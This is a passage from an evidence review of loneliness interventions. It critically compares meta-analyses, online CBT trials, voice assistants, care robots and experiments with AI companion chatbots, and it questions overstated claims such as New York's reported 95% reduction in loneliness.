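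Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues tested the idea more directly by comparing each trial's effect with how lonely its participants were at the start. The effect was 0.04 larger for every extra point on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale. If one trial's participants started ten points lonelier than another's, its SMD would be about 0.4 larger, which is almost the size of the average effect in the larger meta-analysis. The result comes from fewer than 20 comparisons, and trials with lonelier participants may have differed in other ways. Part of the pattern may also come from the SMD itself, which is larger when participants' scores vary less.

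#### What the control group did

Lasgaard and colleagues accepted any type of control group: no programme, a waitlist, usual care or a different programme. Their estimate of −0.50 therefore averages several kinds of comparison. Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues pooled only trials whose control group had no programme or was waiting for one. They left out nine trials that compared two programmes because the comparisons were too different to combine.

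The choice of comparison group can change a therapy's apparent effect. In an American trial by O'Day and colleagues, people with social anxiety received CBT, took a mindfulness course or joined a waitlist. CBT reduced loneliness by 0.29 standard deviations more than the waitlist, and mindfulness by 0.34. The difference between CBT and mindfulness was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same trial could therefore support the claim that CBT reduces loneliness or the claim that it works no better than mindfulness.

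Reviews without control groups are also harder to interpret. *What works to reduce loneliness*, which covers 101 interventions, averages the change from before to after each programme because studies reported this most often. Its figure for psychological interventions is −0.79, larger than the −0.59 in the Danish report's randomised trials, but some of the extra improvement would probably have happened anyway. *Appendix 5 Meta-analyses and Forest plots*, from a British review of the same kind, therefore treats estimates with a control group as the most robust.

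#### Small trials with enormous effects

A few trials in these meta-analyses report effects that are hard to believe. An Iranian trial of four two-hour classes on loneliness and social skills, with 140 women, had an SMD of −3.26. If the standard deviation were 10, that would be a difference of 33 points on a scale with a range of only 60. The SMD was −2.65 in a trial of laughter therapy with 62 older people in Turkey, and −8.81 in a trial of reminiscence therapy with 64 older people in rural China. An SMD of −8.81 is possible on the full UCLA scale only if scores within the groups barely varied. Results like these can reflect very uniform samples, errors in the published figures or groups that differed in some way besides the programme.

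When Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues removed the Chinese trial, their estimate shrank from −0.65 to −0.46. It grew to −0.55 (−0.88 to −0.22) when they also removed the trials with a high risk of bias, so those trials did not have the largest effects. The researchers point out that the Chinese participants already knew each other and that the programme was intensive and drew on local traditions. It may well have worked, but a difference of almost nine standard deviations is a poor guide to what a typical programme achieves.

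The average effect also depends on the statistical model used. *The Role of Psychological Interventions in the Mental Health* includes seven studies of loneliness in older adults, with effects as large as −3.94. Their average is −0.11 under a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study measures the same true effect, and −1.08 under a random-effects model, which allows each programme its own true effect. The gap implies that the most precise studies found little, because they dominate the fixed-effect average. When results vary widely, a random-effects model weights studies more evenly, so an imprecise study with a huge effect counts for almost as much as a precise one with a small effect. Random effects are usually the better choice for programmes this varied, but they give more weight to the trials that deserve the most suspicion.

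#### Trials that nobody published

Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. If many are missing, the published average is too favourable. Researchers look for signs of this by plotting each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large trials should lie close to it, forming a funnel. A gap among the small trials on the less favourable side suggests that some are missing.

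Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues found such a gap. They used a method called trim and fill, which adds invented trials to make the funnel symmetrical and recalculates the average. With seven added trials, their average changed from −0.65 to −0.14 (−0.91 to 0.62). When they excluded the extreme and high-risk trials, the same method gave −0.19 (−0.58 to 0.20). Neither result is statistically significant, and on these figures the average programme might do very little.

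That is the most serious challenge to the optimistic reading, but it is not conclusive. The adjusted intervals are wide enough to include a moderate benefit. A funnel plot can also be lopsided because small trials offer more intensive help or recruit lonelier people, and trim and fill works poorly when true effects vary as much as they do here. The review of mechanisms in older adults found weaker signs of missing trials, and adjusting for them did not change its estimates. Lasgaard and colleagues reduced the risk of missing trials by searching for unpublished reports and dissertations and writing to 59 loneliness researchers, 36 of whom replied. They lowered their GRADE rating for weak methods and inconsistent results, but not for missing trials. The true average effect in randomised trials is probably somewhat closer to zero than −0.50, though nobody can say by how much.

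### An average benefit and a doubtful programme

Even an accurate average would not show whether a particular programme works, because true effects differ between programmes. Statisticians call this heterogeneity and often measure it with I², which estimates the share of variation in trial results that comes from real differences between trials rather than chance. In Lasgaard and colleagues' meta-analysis of 122 trials, I² was 87%.

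Some of these differences are between programmes that seem similar. The Taiwanese reminiscence programme had eight sessions and an effect of −1.00. An American one, also with eight sessions for care home residents, had an effect of 0.10. The American trial had 34 participants and an interval from −0.56 to 0.75, so chance could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Suppose researchers test 25 different programmes, each in a trial so large that chance hardly matters. The effects turn out as follows:

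| True effect (SMD) | Number of programmes |
|---|---|
| −1.1 | 5 |
| −0.8 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 5 |
| +0.1 | 5 |

The average is −0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to −0.3. The average benefit is clear. But five of the 25 programmes left people slightly lonelier, and a town that is about to start a 26th needs to know where its own programme might fall. A prediction interval answers that:

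prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the programmes' true effects, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many trials. In the example, the prediction interval runs from about −1.4 to 0.4. Testing 100 programmes with the same mix of effects would narrow the confidence interval to about −0.6 to −0.4, because the average would be estimated more precisely. The prediction interval would hardly change, because the programmes' effects would still vary as much.

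Real reviews show the same pattern. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Reducing Loneliness Among Adult Cancer Survivors* pools nine studies with 666 participants. For the 122 trials in the Danish report, the between-study variance (τ²) is 0.26, and the formula gives the interval in the table.

| Meta-analysis | Average (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lasgaard and colleagues, just after the programme | −0.50 (−0.60 to −0.39) | about −1.5 to 0.5 |
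| Lasgaard and colleagues, 1–6 months later | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.26) | about −1.2 to 0.4 |
| Cancer survivors | −0.46 (−0.75 to −0.16) | −1.30 to 0.39 |
| Mechanisms in older adults | −1.11 (−2.19 to −0.03) | about −6.9 to 4.7 |

If the true effects in the largest meta-analysis follow a bell curve, about one programme in six does nothing or makes people lonelier. That assumption is rough, a few trials with implausible results widen the spread, and the calculation can't separate differences in trial quality from differences between programmes. In the last row, the interval is so wide that the average is almost no help in predicting how a new programme would do.

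### Does changing thoughts work best?

Psychological programmes, which try to change how lonely people think, had the largest average effect of the four main strategies in the Danish report, but the evidence that they work best is weaker than one would expect from 48 trials. Many researchers have concluded since 2011 that this approach is the best way to reduce loneliness, and a good theory supports it.

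Many of those trials did not test the idea, because the category also includes mindfulness, reminiscence and a programme in which older people worked with clay. The category's lead over the others is also uncertain, because the interval for psychological programmes (−0.77 to −0.41) overlaps heavily with the one for programmes that increase contact (−0.72 to −0.20). Social support is the only strategy that the Danish report singles out as significantly different from the rest, and it did worse.

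There is less evidence on CBT itself. In *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies*, Mary Birken and colleagues pooled seven trials and found an average effect of −0.46 (−0.77 to −0.16), with individual results from −0.03 to −0.99. Five of the seven trials compared CBT with a waitlist, and a sixth compared it with usual treatment. None had a low risk of bias. These trials support the claim that CBT is better than waiting, but they cannot show that it is better than a choir or a weekly visitor, because hardly any participants were offered those alternatives.

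Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues compared the strategies indirectly. CBT and closely related therapies averaged −0.73 over seven comparisons, and social support averaged −0.12 over six. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and both groups of trials used passive controls. Some of the social support programmes were also very light. One, in a German trial, was a single online session of about four minutes, which is a poor test of what a year of friendly visits might do.

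A direct test randomly assigns lonely people to different strategies. Birken and colleagues describe a few such tests. In a Swedish trial, internet-based CBT beat internet-based interpersonal therapy, which concentrates on relationships, by 0.53 standard deviations. In an American trial, housebound older people had either video sessions with a lay coach, who helped them plan rewarding activities, or friendly video visits. Those with the coach were less lonely afterwards. By contrast, CBT and mindfulness did equally well in a trial by O'Day and colleagues.

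In the American trial with housebound people, both groups got regular attention from someone who was kind to them, so attention alone does not explain the coach's advantage. The coaching focused on what people did and made no particular attempt to correct their thoughts. CBT for loneliness also encourages people to stop avoiding others, so its success does not prove that the change in thinking was responsible. The evidence favours structured psychological help over waiting and, more tentatively, over company alone.

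### A benchmark for AI companions

The natural benchmark for AI companions is a standardised mean difference (SMD) in lasting loneliness of about −0.5 at the end of a programme and −0.4 one to six months later. On the 20-item UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, these are reductions of about five and four points relative to control groups. Both estimates have low certainty, combine results from several kinds of control group, and probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

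An AI companion that reached −0.5 would do better than most similar programmes. Chatbots are digital and work one-to-one, and programmes with either feature averaged about −0.3. SBU's *Interventions to reduce involuntary loneliness*, a summary by a Swedish government agency, includes a similar figure, −0.27, for programmes delivered at home. Regular company without therapy averaged −0.32. A companion that reached about −0.3 would therefore help about as much as much of the individual support that charities and health services already offer lonely people.

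The effect for self-administered programmes, −0.11, suggests expecting less from chatbots, since nobody leads a chat with a bot either. But most of these programmes were courses that could not hold a conversation. A chatbot might avoid their problem if they did poorly because participants received no encouragement or replies, but it would not if they did poorly because no other person was involved.

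Chatbot trials should also be compared with similar programmes. Many people who use chatbots are not especially lonely, so a trial that admits everyone should be compared with the average of −0.41 for programmes without a loneliness requirement, rather than with −0.77. For trials shorter than four weeks, the relevant average is −0.34. No comparable pooled figure exists for active controls, so if a chatbot reduces loneliness by 0.1 more than journaling does, these meta-analyses cannot show whether a befriending scheme would have done better under the same conditions.

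The figure of −0.41 for one to six months comes from people whose course had ended, so any gains they had made no longer depended on it. Someone who still talks to an AI companion every evening is closer to a person whose volunteer still visits. Researchers can measure such a user's loneliness after several months of use, which shows whether the companion keeps helping, or some time after the user has stopped, which shows whether any benefit lasts without it. Only the second result is directly comparable with the −0.41.

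Estimates of the effects of both chatbots and older interventions are uncertain. Two thirds of the older trials had fewer than 100 participants, so one careful chatbot trial with a thousand people could provide better evidence about that chatbot than a typical older trial provides about a support group. If the chatbot trial found an effect of −0.20 against a waitlist, the effect would be smaller than the average of −0.32 for social support but within that average's confidence interval (−0.47 to −0.16). This result wouldn't show whether the chatbot was worse than a human visitor or just as good. To find out, researchers would have to assign lonely people to one or the other and follow both groups for months.

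## Trials of earlier technology: online therapy, voice assistants and robots

Digital programmes had an average effect of about −0.30 in the Danish report, but they vary widely. Some deliver a therapy, such as online CBT. Others connect people with each other, for example by video call. A few, such as voice assistants and robot pets, are meant to provide company themselves. AI companions also mainly offer company, the approach researchers have studied least. *Digital bridges to social connection*, a review of 40 studies with 6,062 participants, classified 25 of the studies as psychological and only four as robot-based.

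### An average of seven unlike trials

Meier (2026), in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, pooled seven randomised trials with 580 participants aged 14 to 100. The average effect was −0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.17), where negative values mean less loneliness. On the 20-item UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, that is a reduction of about two points, and the confidence interval runs from a reduction of about six points to an increase of nearly two. The prediction interval for a new programme is wider, from −1.14 to 0.63. Meier rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

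The table lists the seven trials. The last column, a rough check on the published effects, is the treated group's change in average score minus the control group's change, divided by the standard deviation at the start. The average scores come from Meier.

| Technology and participants | Control group | Weeks | SMD in the meta-analysis | SMD from the printed averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapy:** online self-help for distress, Swiss adults | Waitlist | 3 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
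| Therapy chatbot, young Polish adults | Self-help book | 2 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Online self-care programme, American high school students | Waitlist | 4 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Group CBT over Zoom, older Israelis | Waitlist | 3.5 | −0.82 | −0.46 |
| **Contact:** online support group, chronically ill American women | Usual care | 22 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Video calls with family, American nursing homes | Usual care | 14 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
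| **Company:** robot seal, care home residents in New Zealand | Usual activities | 12 | −1.05 | −0.67 |

The two columns are inconsistent. Among the American students, loneliness fell by 8.5 points with the programme and by 1.0 on the waitlist, but the meta-analysis lists an effect of exactly zero, so either the averages or the effect must be wrong. A simple average of the last column is −0.36, which is closer to the Danish figure for digital programmes. Meier's pooled estimate is therefore weak evidence that technology does not work, and even weaker evidence about any one kind of technology, because seven trials were too few to compare the kinds.

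The best-known trials of online therapy for loneliness are also missing from Meier's analysis. This may be because Meier included only trials that had published enough data to calculate the change in each group, and did not ask researchers for missing figures.

### Online therapy

Anton Käll, a psychologist at Linköping University in Sweden, led several of these trials. The pilot's 73 participants all scored above 40 on the UCLA scale and felt distressed by lasting loneliness. *Internet-based cognitive behavior therapy may help treat loneliness, study suggests* (Ellwood, 2020) describes an eight-week course in which participants worked out what kind of contact they valued, did more of what might lead to it, and dealt with obstacles such as sensitivity to rejection. In an interview with Linköping University (2021), Käll said that participants learn not to judge a meeting by how it felt at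 the time, because people may need a while to discover what they have in common. At the end, the 36 people who took the course were less lonely than the 37 on the waitlist, with an SMD of −0.77.

Two years later, 44 of the 73 answered the questionnaires again. Their loneliness had fallen further, and nearly 60% of them (about 26 people, or just over a third of the 73) had improved by more than measurement error would explain. The waitlist group was due to receive the course after the trial, so there was no untreated group for comparison over those two years. On average, participants reported using fewer than three of the techniques, and no technique was linked to improvement.

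*Therapist-Guided Internet-Based Treatments for Loneliness* (Käll, Bäck and colleagues, 2021) was the next trial and a larger one. It assigned 170 adults to nine weeks of online CBT or online interpersonal therapy, or to a waitlist. Both therapies had nine modules of text and exercises. A therapist sent written feedback each Monday, and participants could message the therapist in between and expect an answer within a working day. CBT reduced loneliness by 5.2 points more than the waitlist on the 20-item UCLA scale (SMD −0.71). Interpersonal therapy reduced it by only 1.4 points more than the waitlist, a difference that could be due to chance.

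That comparison makes it unlikely that weekly attention alone produced the effect of CBT, because people in interpersonal therapy got the same attention. But the advantage may not last. Over the next four months, loneliness rose by 1.7 points in the CBT group and fell by 1.3 points in the interpersonal therapy group. Neither change was significant, but together they reduced the gap between the groups from 3.9 points to about one. *Interventions to Reduce Loneliness in Community-Living Older Adults* counts 61 of the 170 participants as lost to follow-up. The study had no control group by the four-month follow-up, and Käll and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have improved anyway.

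#### What a human coach adds

In *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, Seewer, Skoko and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the benefit of SOLUS-D, the German-language CBT course, comes from a human coach. They assigned 243 lonely adults to the course with weekly messages from a coach, the course with automated messages, or a waitlist. Two thirds scored higher for loneliness than 95% of the German population, and on average participants had been lonely for about ten years or more. The researchers measured loneliness with a nine-item version of the UCLA scale and counted a fall of at least three points as a reliable improvement.

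| Group | People | Average score before and after ten weeks | SMD against the waitlist | Reliably improved | Did not complete the final questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course with a coach | 98 | 24.0 → 20.5 | −0.80 | 48% | 29% |
| Course with automated messages | 97 | 24.7 → 21.9 | −0.34 | 41% | 34% |
| Waitlist | 48 | 24.2 → 23.1 | – | 31% | 4% |

At the end, the coached group was less lonely than the group with automated messages by 0.42 standard deviations. A weekly message from a person therefore made about as much difference as the course did without one. Seewer and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt the coach valued and understood them, or may have worked harder because someone was checking. The coached group did spend longer on the course, an average of 563 minutes compared with 370, but did not open significantly more modules.

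An AI companion that replies well might supply part of what the coach did if people need to feel understood, but it might not if they need to feel answerable to another person. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, because its automated messages did not hold a conversation. According to *Internet-based self-help for loneliness from the users’ perspective*, a later interview study with participants, both kinds of message were mainly there to keep people using the course.

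The results also bear on the theory behind CBT. Compared with the waitlist group, people who took the course became less sensitive to rejection and avoided social situations less, but their explanations of ambiguous events did not improve significantly more. They became less lonely even though their social networks did not grow, at least within ten weeks.

Online courses for loneliness do not always work. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, describes a Swiss internet programme, NümEinsam, that reduced loneliness no more than its control condition did.

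### Video calls and online groups

Online contact has a weaker record than online therapy. In the trial of video calls, researchers randomly chose which of five American nursing homes would offer residents calls with their families. After 14 weeks, loneliness had fallen by 2.9 points on a ten-item UCLA scale among residents with the calls, and by 2.3 points among those without. Calls may do little for residents who see their families anyway, or 14 weeks of calls may not be enough to make a difference. With only five homes, one unusually friendly or badly run home could also have hidden an effect.

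The online support group let chronically ill women in rural areas post messages to each other at any time. Their loneliness fell by 2.6 points on the 20-item scale, against 0.9 in the control group. This small difference is weak evidence that the group helped, because many more people dropped out of one group than the other. The 2026 review of programmes for older people reports two results for Fik@ room, a Swedish website where older people could meet. One study found no reduction in loneliness, and another found a benefit at six weeks that had disappeared by twelve weeks.

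The exception was a trial that combined social contact with therapy. *Teaching and Practicing Cognitive-Behavioral and Mindfulness Skills in a Web-Based Platform* describes a course of seven group sessions for 82 Israelis aged 65 to 90, recruited between March and June 2020, when the pandemic kept many of them at home. Participants learned the skills together over Zoom. They became less lonely in three and a half weeks, while people on the waitlist became slightly lonelier. The waitlist group had only 18 members, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of meeting the same people twice a week.

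### Robots and voice assistants as company

PARO is a furry robot seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes or speaks to it, but it cannot hold a conversation. In the New Zealand trial, 40 people in a hospital and rest home either spent time with PARO or continued their usual activities, and 34 of them provided data for the analysis. Over 12 weeks, average loneliness fell from 36.4 to 32.2 in the PARO group and rose from 31.7 to 33.9 in the control group.

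Meier's effect of −1.05 is the largest in the meta-analysis, but it depends heavily on the groups' baseline scores. By chance, the PARO group began almost five points lonelier, so some of its improvement was probably a return to its usual level. Comparing only the final scores, as the basic SMD formula does, gives a difference of 1.7 points, or an SMD of about −0.2. The best estimate probably lies between these two effects, but groups of 17 people are too small to narrow the range much. A robot seal in a shared building may also start conversations among residents and staff, so some of the benefit may come from human company.

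In *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave Amazon Echo devices, which run the voice assistant Alexa, to 34 people aged 50 to 98 (average 77) who lived alone in independent living facilities. For 12 weeks, the participants followed a daily routine of at least half an hour. They wished Alexa good morning and good night, asked for jokes and riddles, played a guessing game, listened to music and called people they already knew.

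Participants' average answer to the UCLA questions fell from 1.85 to 1.65. On the usual 20-to-80 scale, this is a drop from 37 to 33 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. Everyone in the study had an Echo, so there was no comparison group, and the drop could have had other causes. The study began just after American cities relaxed their pandemic restrictions, when many older people were starting to see others again.

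The study did compare two models. People with the Echo Show, which has a screen, had a median drop equivalent to nine points on the full scale, compared with three for people with the speaker-only Echo Dot. Jones and colleagues suggest that older people take in more when they can both see and hear, and that faces and body language create a stronger sense of company. Alexa has no face, but people on video calls do, and the routine included calls to friends and family. In *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026), Jones recalls that one participant's "face lit up" when he used his Echo to video-call his niece, whom he had not seen for a long time, and caught her driving a combine harvester.

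The extra benefit of video may therefore have come from talking with relatives through Alexa. The researchers recorded every interaction but did not test the effect of calls separately from the rest of the routine. They also gave everyone in the same facility the same model to keep the groups apart, so differences between facilities, such as a livelier dining room, could explain part of the gap.

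In *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (2021), Jones, Hanus and colleagues tested whether treating Alexa as a person helps with loneliness. They gave an Echo to 16 people aged 75 or over and tracked them for four weeks. The participants' loneliness fell from 2.22 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. People who greeted Alexa more often, with phrases such as "Alexa, I'm home", improved more. Those who were lonelier at the start also greeted it more, which fits Cacioppo and Hawkley's view that lonely people see more human qualities in gadgets.

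However, the greetings may have had no effect. The loneliest participants greeted Alexa most, and they were the most likely to improve anyway. The researchers adjusted for participants' use of computers and apps but not for their initial loneliness. With six predictors and 16 people, the analysis could also have produced a strong result by chance. Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024), in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, also measured loneliness before and after four weeks with an Echo, in 15 people.

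### New York's 95% reduction in loneliness

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop robot with a tablet. It starts conversations itself, asks what its owner had for dinner and tells jokes. In May 2022, New York State announced that it would give more than 800 ElliQ robots to older residents. On 1 August 2023, the state's Office for the Aging and Intuition Robotics jointly announced "a 95% reduction in loneliness" in a press release that OurCrowd (2023) reproduced.

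The 95% figure for ElliQ cannot be a fall in total UCLA scores. Even a drop from the highest possible score, 80, to the lowest, 20, is a reduction of only 75%, and the maximum on the three-item form is 67%. The figure is more likely the share of users who said they felt less lonely, or who agreed that ElliQ helped. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) explains the figure with usage data, reporting that people interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day and that 75% of the interactions related to their well-being. Frequent use shows that people liked the robot, but a lonely person may use it often and still be lonely.

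It is also unclear how many people the figure describes. The press release refers to a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers, but eight weeks later Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 had received an ElliQ. WAMC (2023), a public radio station, also reported that the state had not yet handed out all the robots.

Even if 95% of the users who answered did feel less lonely than before, there was no control group to show how much of the change was due to the robot. At least four other things could have contributed.

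People who start using a device when they are especially lonely may become less lonely even without it. One ElliQ user whom Fortune interviewed had lost her husband of 65 years the previous November. She wondered whether she could have got through the following months without the robot: "with her here, I have somebody to talk to." She may well be right that it helped, but the first months after such a loss are often the worst, and many widowed people would feel less lonely later without a robot. A smart-speaker study, *Like another human being in the room*, includes a similar case, a 92-year-old man who had recently lost his wife and moved into supported accommodation. After eight weeks he felt less lonely and credited the speaker, but he had also had eight weeks to settle in. In the SOLUS-D trial, 31% of the people on the waitlist improved reliably without the course.

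People who dislike a device tend to stop using it and stop answering questions about it, so results from the remaining users can overstate its benefit. If 100 people receive a robot and 60 still use it a year later, 57 of whom feel less lonely, the success rate among users is 95%. If the other 40 feel no better, the rate among everyone who received a robot is 57%. Even in the carefully run trial of SOLUS-D, about three in ten people given the course did not complete the final questionnaire.

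Someone who has received a free robot from a state agency may want to please the agency by saying that it helped, particularly if they fear losing it. The wording of the question also matters. When Seewer and colleagues asked participants directly whether they felt lonely, reported loneliness fell substantially in all three groups, including the waitlist, and the groups did not differ significantly. The groups did differ significantly on the less direct UCLA questions.

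Older people usually need someone to set up a new device and explain it. In the 2021 Echo study, researchers installed the devices in participants' homes, taught them the commands and reminded those who used the devices too little. This human contact could itself reduce loneliness for a while in people who have few visitors.

*A Digital App-Based Intervention (Platoniq) to Reduce Loneliness* reports an effect of 0.71 after four weeks, based on the change in a single group with no control. Online CBT had an effect of the same size in Käll's larger trial, but that effect was measured against a waitlist. App users' scores fell by 2.2 points on the nine-item scale, while scores on the same scale fell by 1.1 points in the waitlist group of the SOLUS-D trial. The periods and participants differed, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the app's apparent benefit could have occurred without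 it.

New York could have had a control group at almost no cost. The state had promised more than 800 robots and took over a year to deliver the first few hundred. If it had drawn lots to decide who got one first, and asked everyone the UCLA questions at the start and six months later, the answers from people still waiting would have shown how much loneliness changes without an ElliQ.

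## Experiments with a single conversation or a week of use

De Freitas and colleagues tested AI companions in experiments with randomly assigned control groups, whereas New York's ElliQ program had no control group. They released a preprint in 2024, and the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a revised version in 2026. Most of the experiments involve a single 15-minute conversation, and one involves a daily conversation for a week. All of them measure momentary loneliness by having participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale, usually just before and just after using a chatbot.

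### Loneliness in conversations and app reviews

The researchers first looked for signs that lonely people use companion apps. They obtained two days of conversations from Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008, and trained a language model to find messages that expressed loneliness. After checking its results by hand, they counted 156 conversations with such messages out of 3,201, or 4.9%. One user wrote, "I've never had a friend before I met you." The true share of lonely users is probably higher, since few people say they are lonely. The conversations the model flagged lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the others.

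They also found that loneliness came up in 19.5% of 14,440 app store reviews of Replika, but in only 0.4% of 8,627 reviews of ChatGPT. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave the app 4.7 stars on average, and the rest gave it 4.0. This suggests that many lonely people like Replika, but it is weak evidence that Replika makes them less lonely. Lonely people may simply enjoy such apps more, as one Cleverbot reviewer implied: "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun".

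### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

In April 2023, the researchers recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and gave each one of five activities for 15 minutes. Some chatted with "Jessie", a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and had instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative. The rest chatted with a version of Jessie that posed as a human, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without a device or pet. The table covers the 227 people the researchers kept in the main analysis.

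| Activity | People | Loneliness before → after | Change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 → 26.8 | −6.8 | −0.25 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 → 32.8 | −9.9 | −0.30 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 → 31.3 | −7.1 | −0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 → 28.8 | −3.1 | −0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 → 46.1 | +4.9 | +0.15 |

De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot relieved loneliness "on par" with a person. The two groups' changes in loneliness are almost identical, but the preprint contains no direct test of the difference between them. The researchers inferred that the two activities worked equally well after finding that each group's change differed from zero, but both changes could differ from zero and still differ from each other.

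In a rough calculation made for this report from their published statistics, talking to a person reduced loneliness by about 0.4 points more than talking to the chatbot, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3 points less to 7.0 points more. Talking to a person could therefore be twice as effective as talking to the chatbot, or much less effective. To show that the two are equivalent, researchers would have to choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. If they chose two points, they would need at least 500 people in each group instead of about 50.

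The chatbot's advantage over YouTube has the same weakness. Loneliness dropped significantly after the chatbot but not after YouTube, yet the difference between the two drops is 3.7 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 8.4, which includes zero. The chatbot clearly beat doing nothing, by 11.7 points. However, 4.9 of those points come from people becoming lonelier while they sat by themselves, and sitting alone is a harsher comparison than an ordinary afternoon.

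The human partner was also a modest standard to match. Participants typed to an anonymous stranger who was paid the same $3 and had no instructions to be kind or interesting, whereas Jessie was instructed to be good company. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, accurately describes the result as a comparison with "a human stranger". The marketing scholar Erik Hermann left out that detail when he told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the paper shows AI companions can reduce loneliness "on par with human interactions".

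#### Exclusions and the chatbot that posed as a human

De Freitas and colleagues excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing comprehension checks. Excluding so many people can bias an experiment if those dropped from one group differ from those dropped from another. Here a confusing question seems to have been the cause, since about three quarters of the excluded people gave the same wrong answer when asked whether they had first predicted their feelings and then reported them. The results stayed significant and in the same direction when the researchers added back everyone who had failed that question, so the exclusions probably did not create the effect.

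Loneliness fell most in the group that talked to the version of Jessie posing as a human, but this doesn't show that people benefit from believing they are talking to a person. Only 37% of the group believed it, and the researchers analysed only those people, who may have believed it because their conversations went unusually well. The group also began lonelier than the others, which left more room for improvement. Some of its members were supposed to talk to a person but joined this group when no partner appeared within a minute.

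Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, tested the belief more cleanly. All 279 participants vented to a partner whose replies came from an AI, but one of the two conditions presented the partner as a human. Loneliness fell in both conditions, and the benefits were comparable. Because every participant vented to a partner, the experiment can't show how much of the relief came from the partner and how much from putting a problem into words.

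Expecting to feel better is unlikely to explain these results on its own. When De Freitas and colleagues asked participants for predictions, those in the chatbot group expected less relief than they later reported, though people also underestimated the relief they would get from YouTube.

### A conversation every day for a week

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues tested an improved version of Jessie in a longer experiment. The chatbot now used GPT-4, remembered details from earlier conversations and checked in if the user went quiet for two minutes. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days and rated their loneliness before and after each session. The control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day, which took less than a minute and a half. The main analysis covers the people who completed all seven days, 314 with the companion and 362 in the control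 group.

Loneliness fell during the sessions on every day of the week. Averaged over all seven days, it fell by 5.90 points (0.20 standard deviations), from 36.64 before a session to 30.74 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six. After their sessions, companion users were also less lonely than the control group, by an estimated 5.5 points in a statistical model.

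#### What was left by the next day

The second comparison sounds like evidence that a week with a companion makes people less lonely in general. But it sets the companion group's best moment of the day against an ordinary moment in the control group's day. The scores from just before each session are more informative about lasting relief, because by then almost a day had usually passed since the previous conversation. De Freitas and colleagues did not compare those scores with the control group's, but their figures make it possible to estimate the result. The calculation is this report's own:

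control group's average ≈ 30.74 + 5.46 = 36.20

companion group's average before sessions = 36.64

difference ≈ +0.4 points

Companion users began their sessions about as lonely as people who had no companion. They felt about six points less lonely when they finished, but the advantage was gone by the next day. The 5.46-point gap is the model's estimate for the start of the week. The average gap over the week was about 5.2 points, which would put the control group at 35.9 and leave the conclusion unchanged.

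The preprint gives daily averages for the three days when the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. The last column is an estimate of the companion group's score before the session, calculated by adding back the average drop of 5.9 points.

| Day | Control group | Companion group after session | Gap | Companion group before session (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 4.2 | 38.8 |
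| 3 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 3.2 | 37.7 |
| 5 | 33.1 | 28.9 | 4.2 | 34.8 |

On these days, companion users seem to have started their sessions slightly lonelier than the control group. This probably doesn't indicate harm, because the companion did worst on these days. The trend is more informative. Between day 2 and day 5, loneliness fell by 4.0 points in both groups, so the gap between them stayed the same. If each conversation had added a lasting benefit, the gap should have grown.

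Loneliness thus fell over the week whether or not people had a companion. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. People also tend to report fewer bad feelings when they answer the same questionnaire repeatedly. If the study had lacked a control group, a company could easily have credited its app with the decline.

Even a comparison with the control group can mislead if it mixes the two kinds of measurement. Jakob Nielsen (2024), in an article also called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reported that loneliness fell 17 points over the week with the companion and 10 without it, and credited the companion with the seven-point difference. The 17-point drop seems to have been measured from before the first session to after the last one. If so, it includes the immediate relief from the final conversation, which accounts for most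 of the difference.

The gap between the groups has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the data are compatible with a lasting benefit of up to about four points, or 0.13 standard deviations. The calculation is also limited because the average before sessions includes the first day, when nobody had met Jessie yet. Few people would expect a befriending scheme to change someone's general level of loneliness after seven 15-minute visits in a week, so the experiment cannot rule out a benefit that takes months to develop. Trials of two to four weeks test that possibility a little further.

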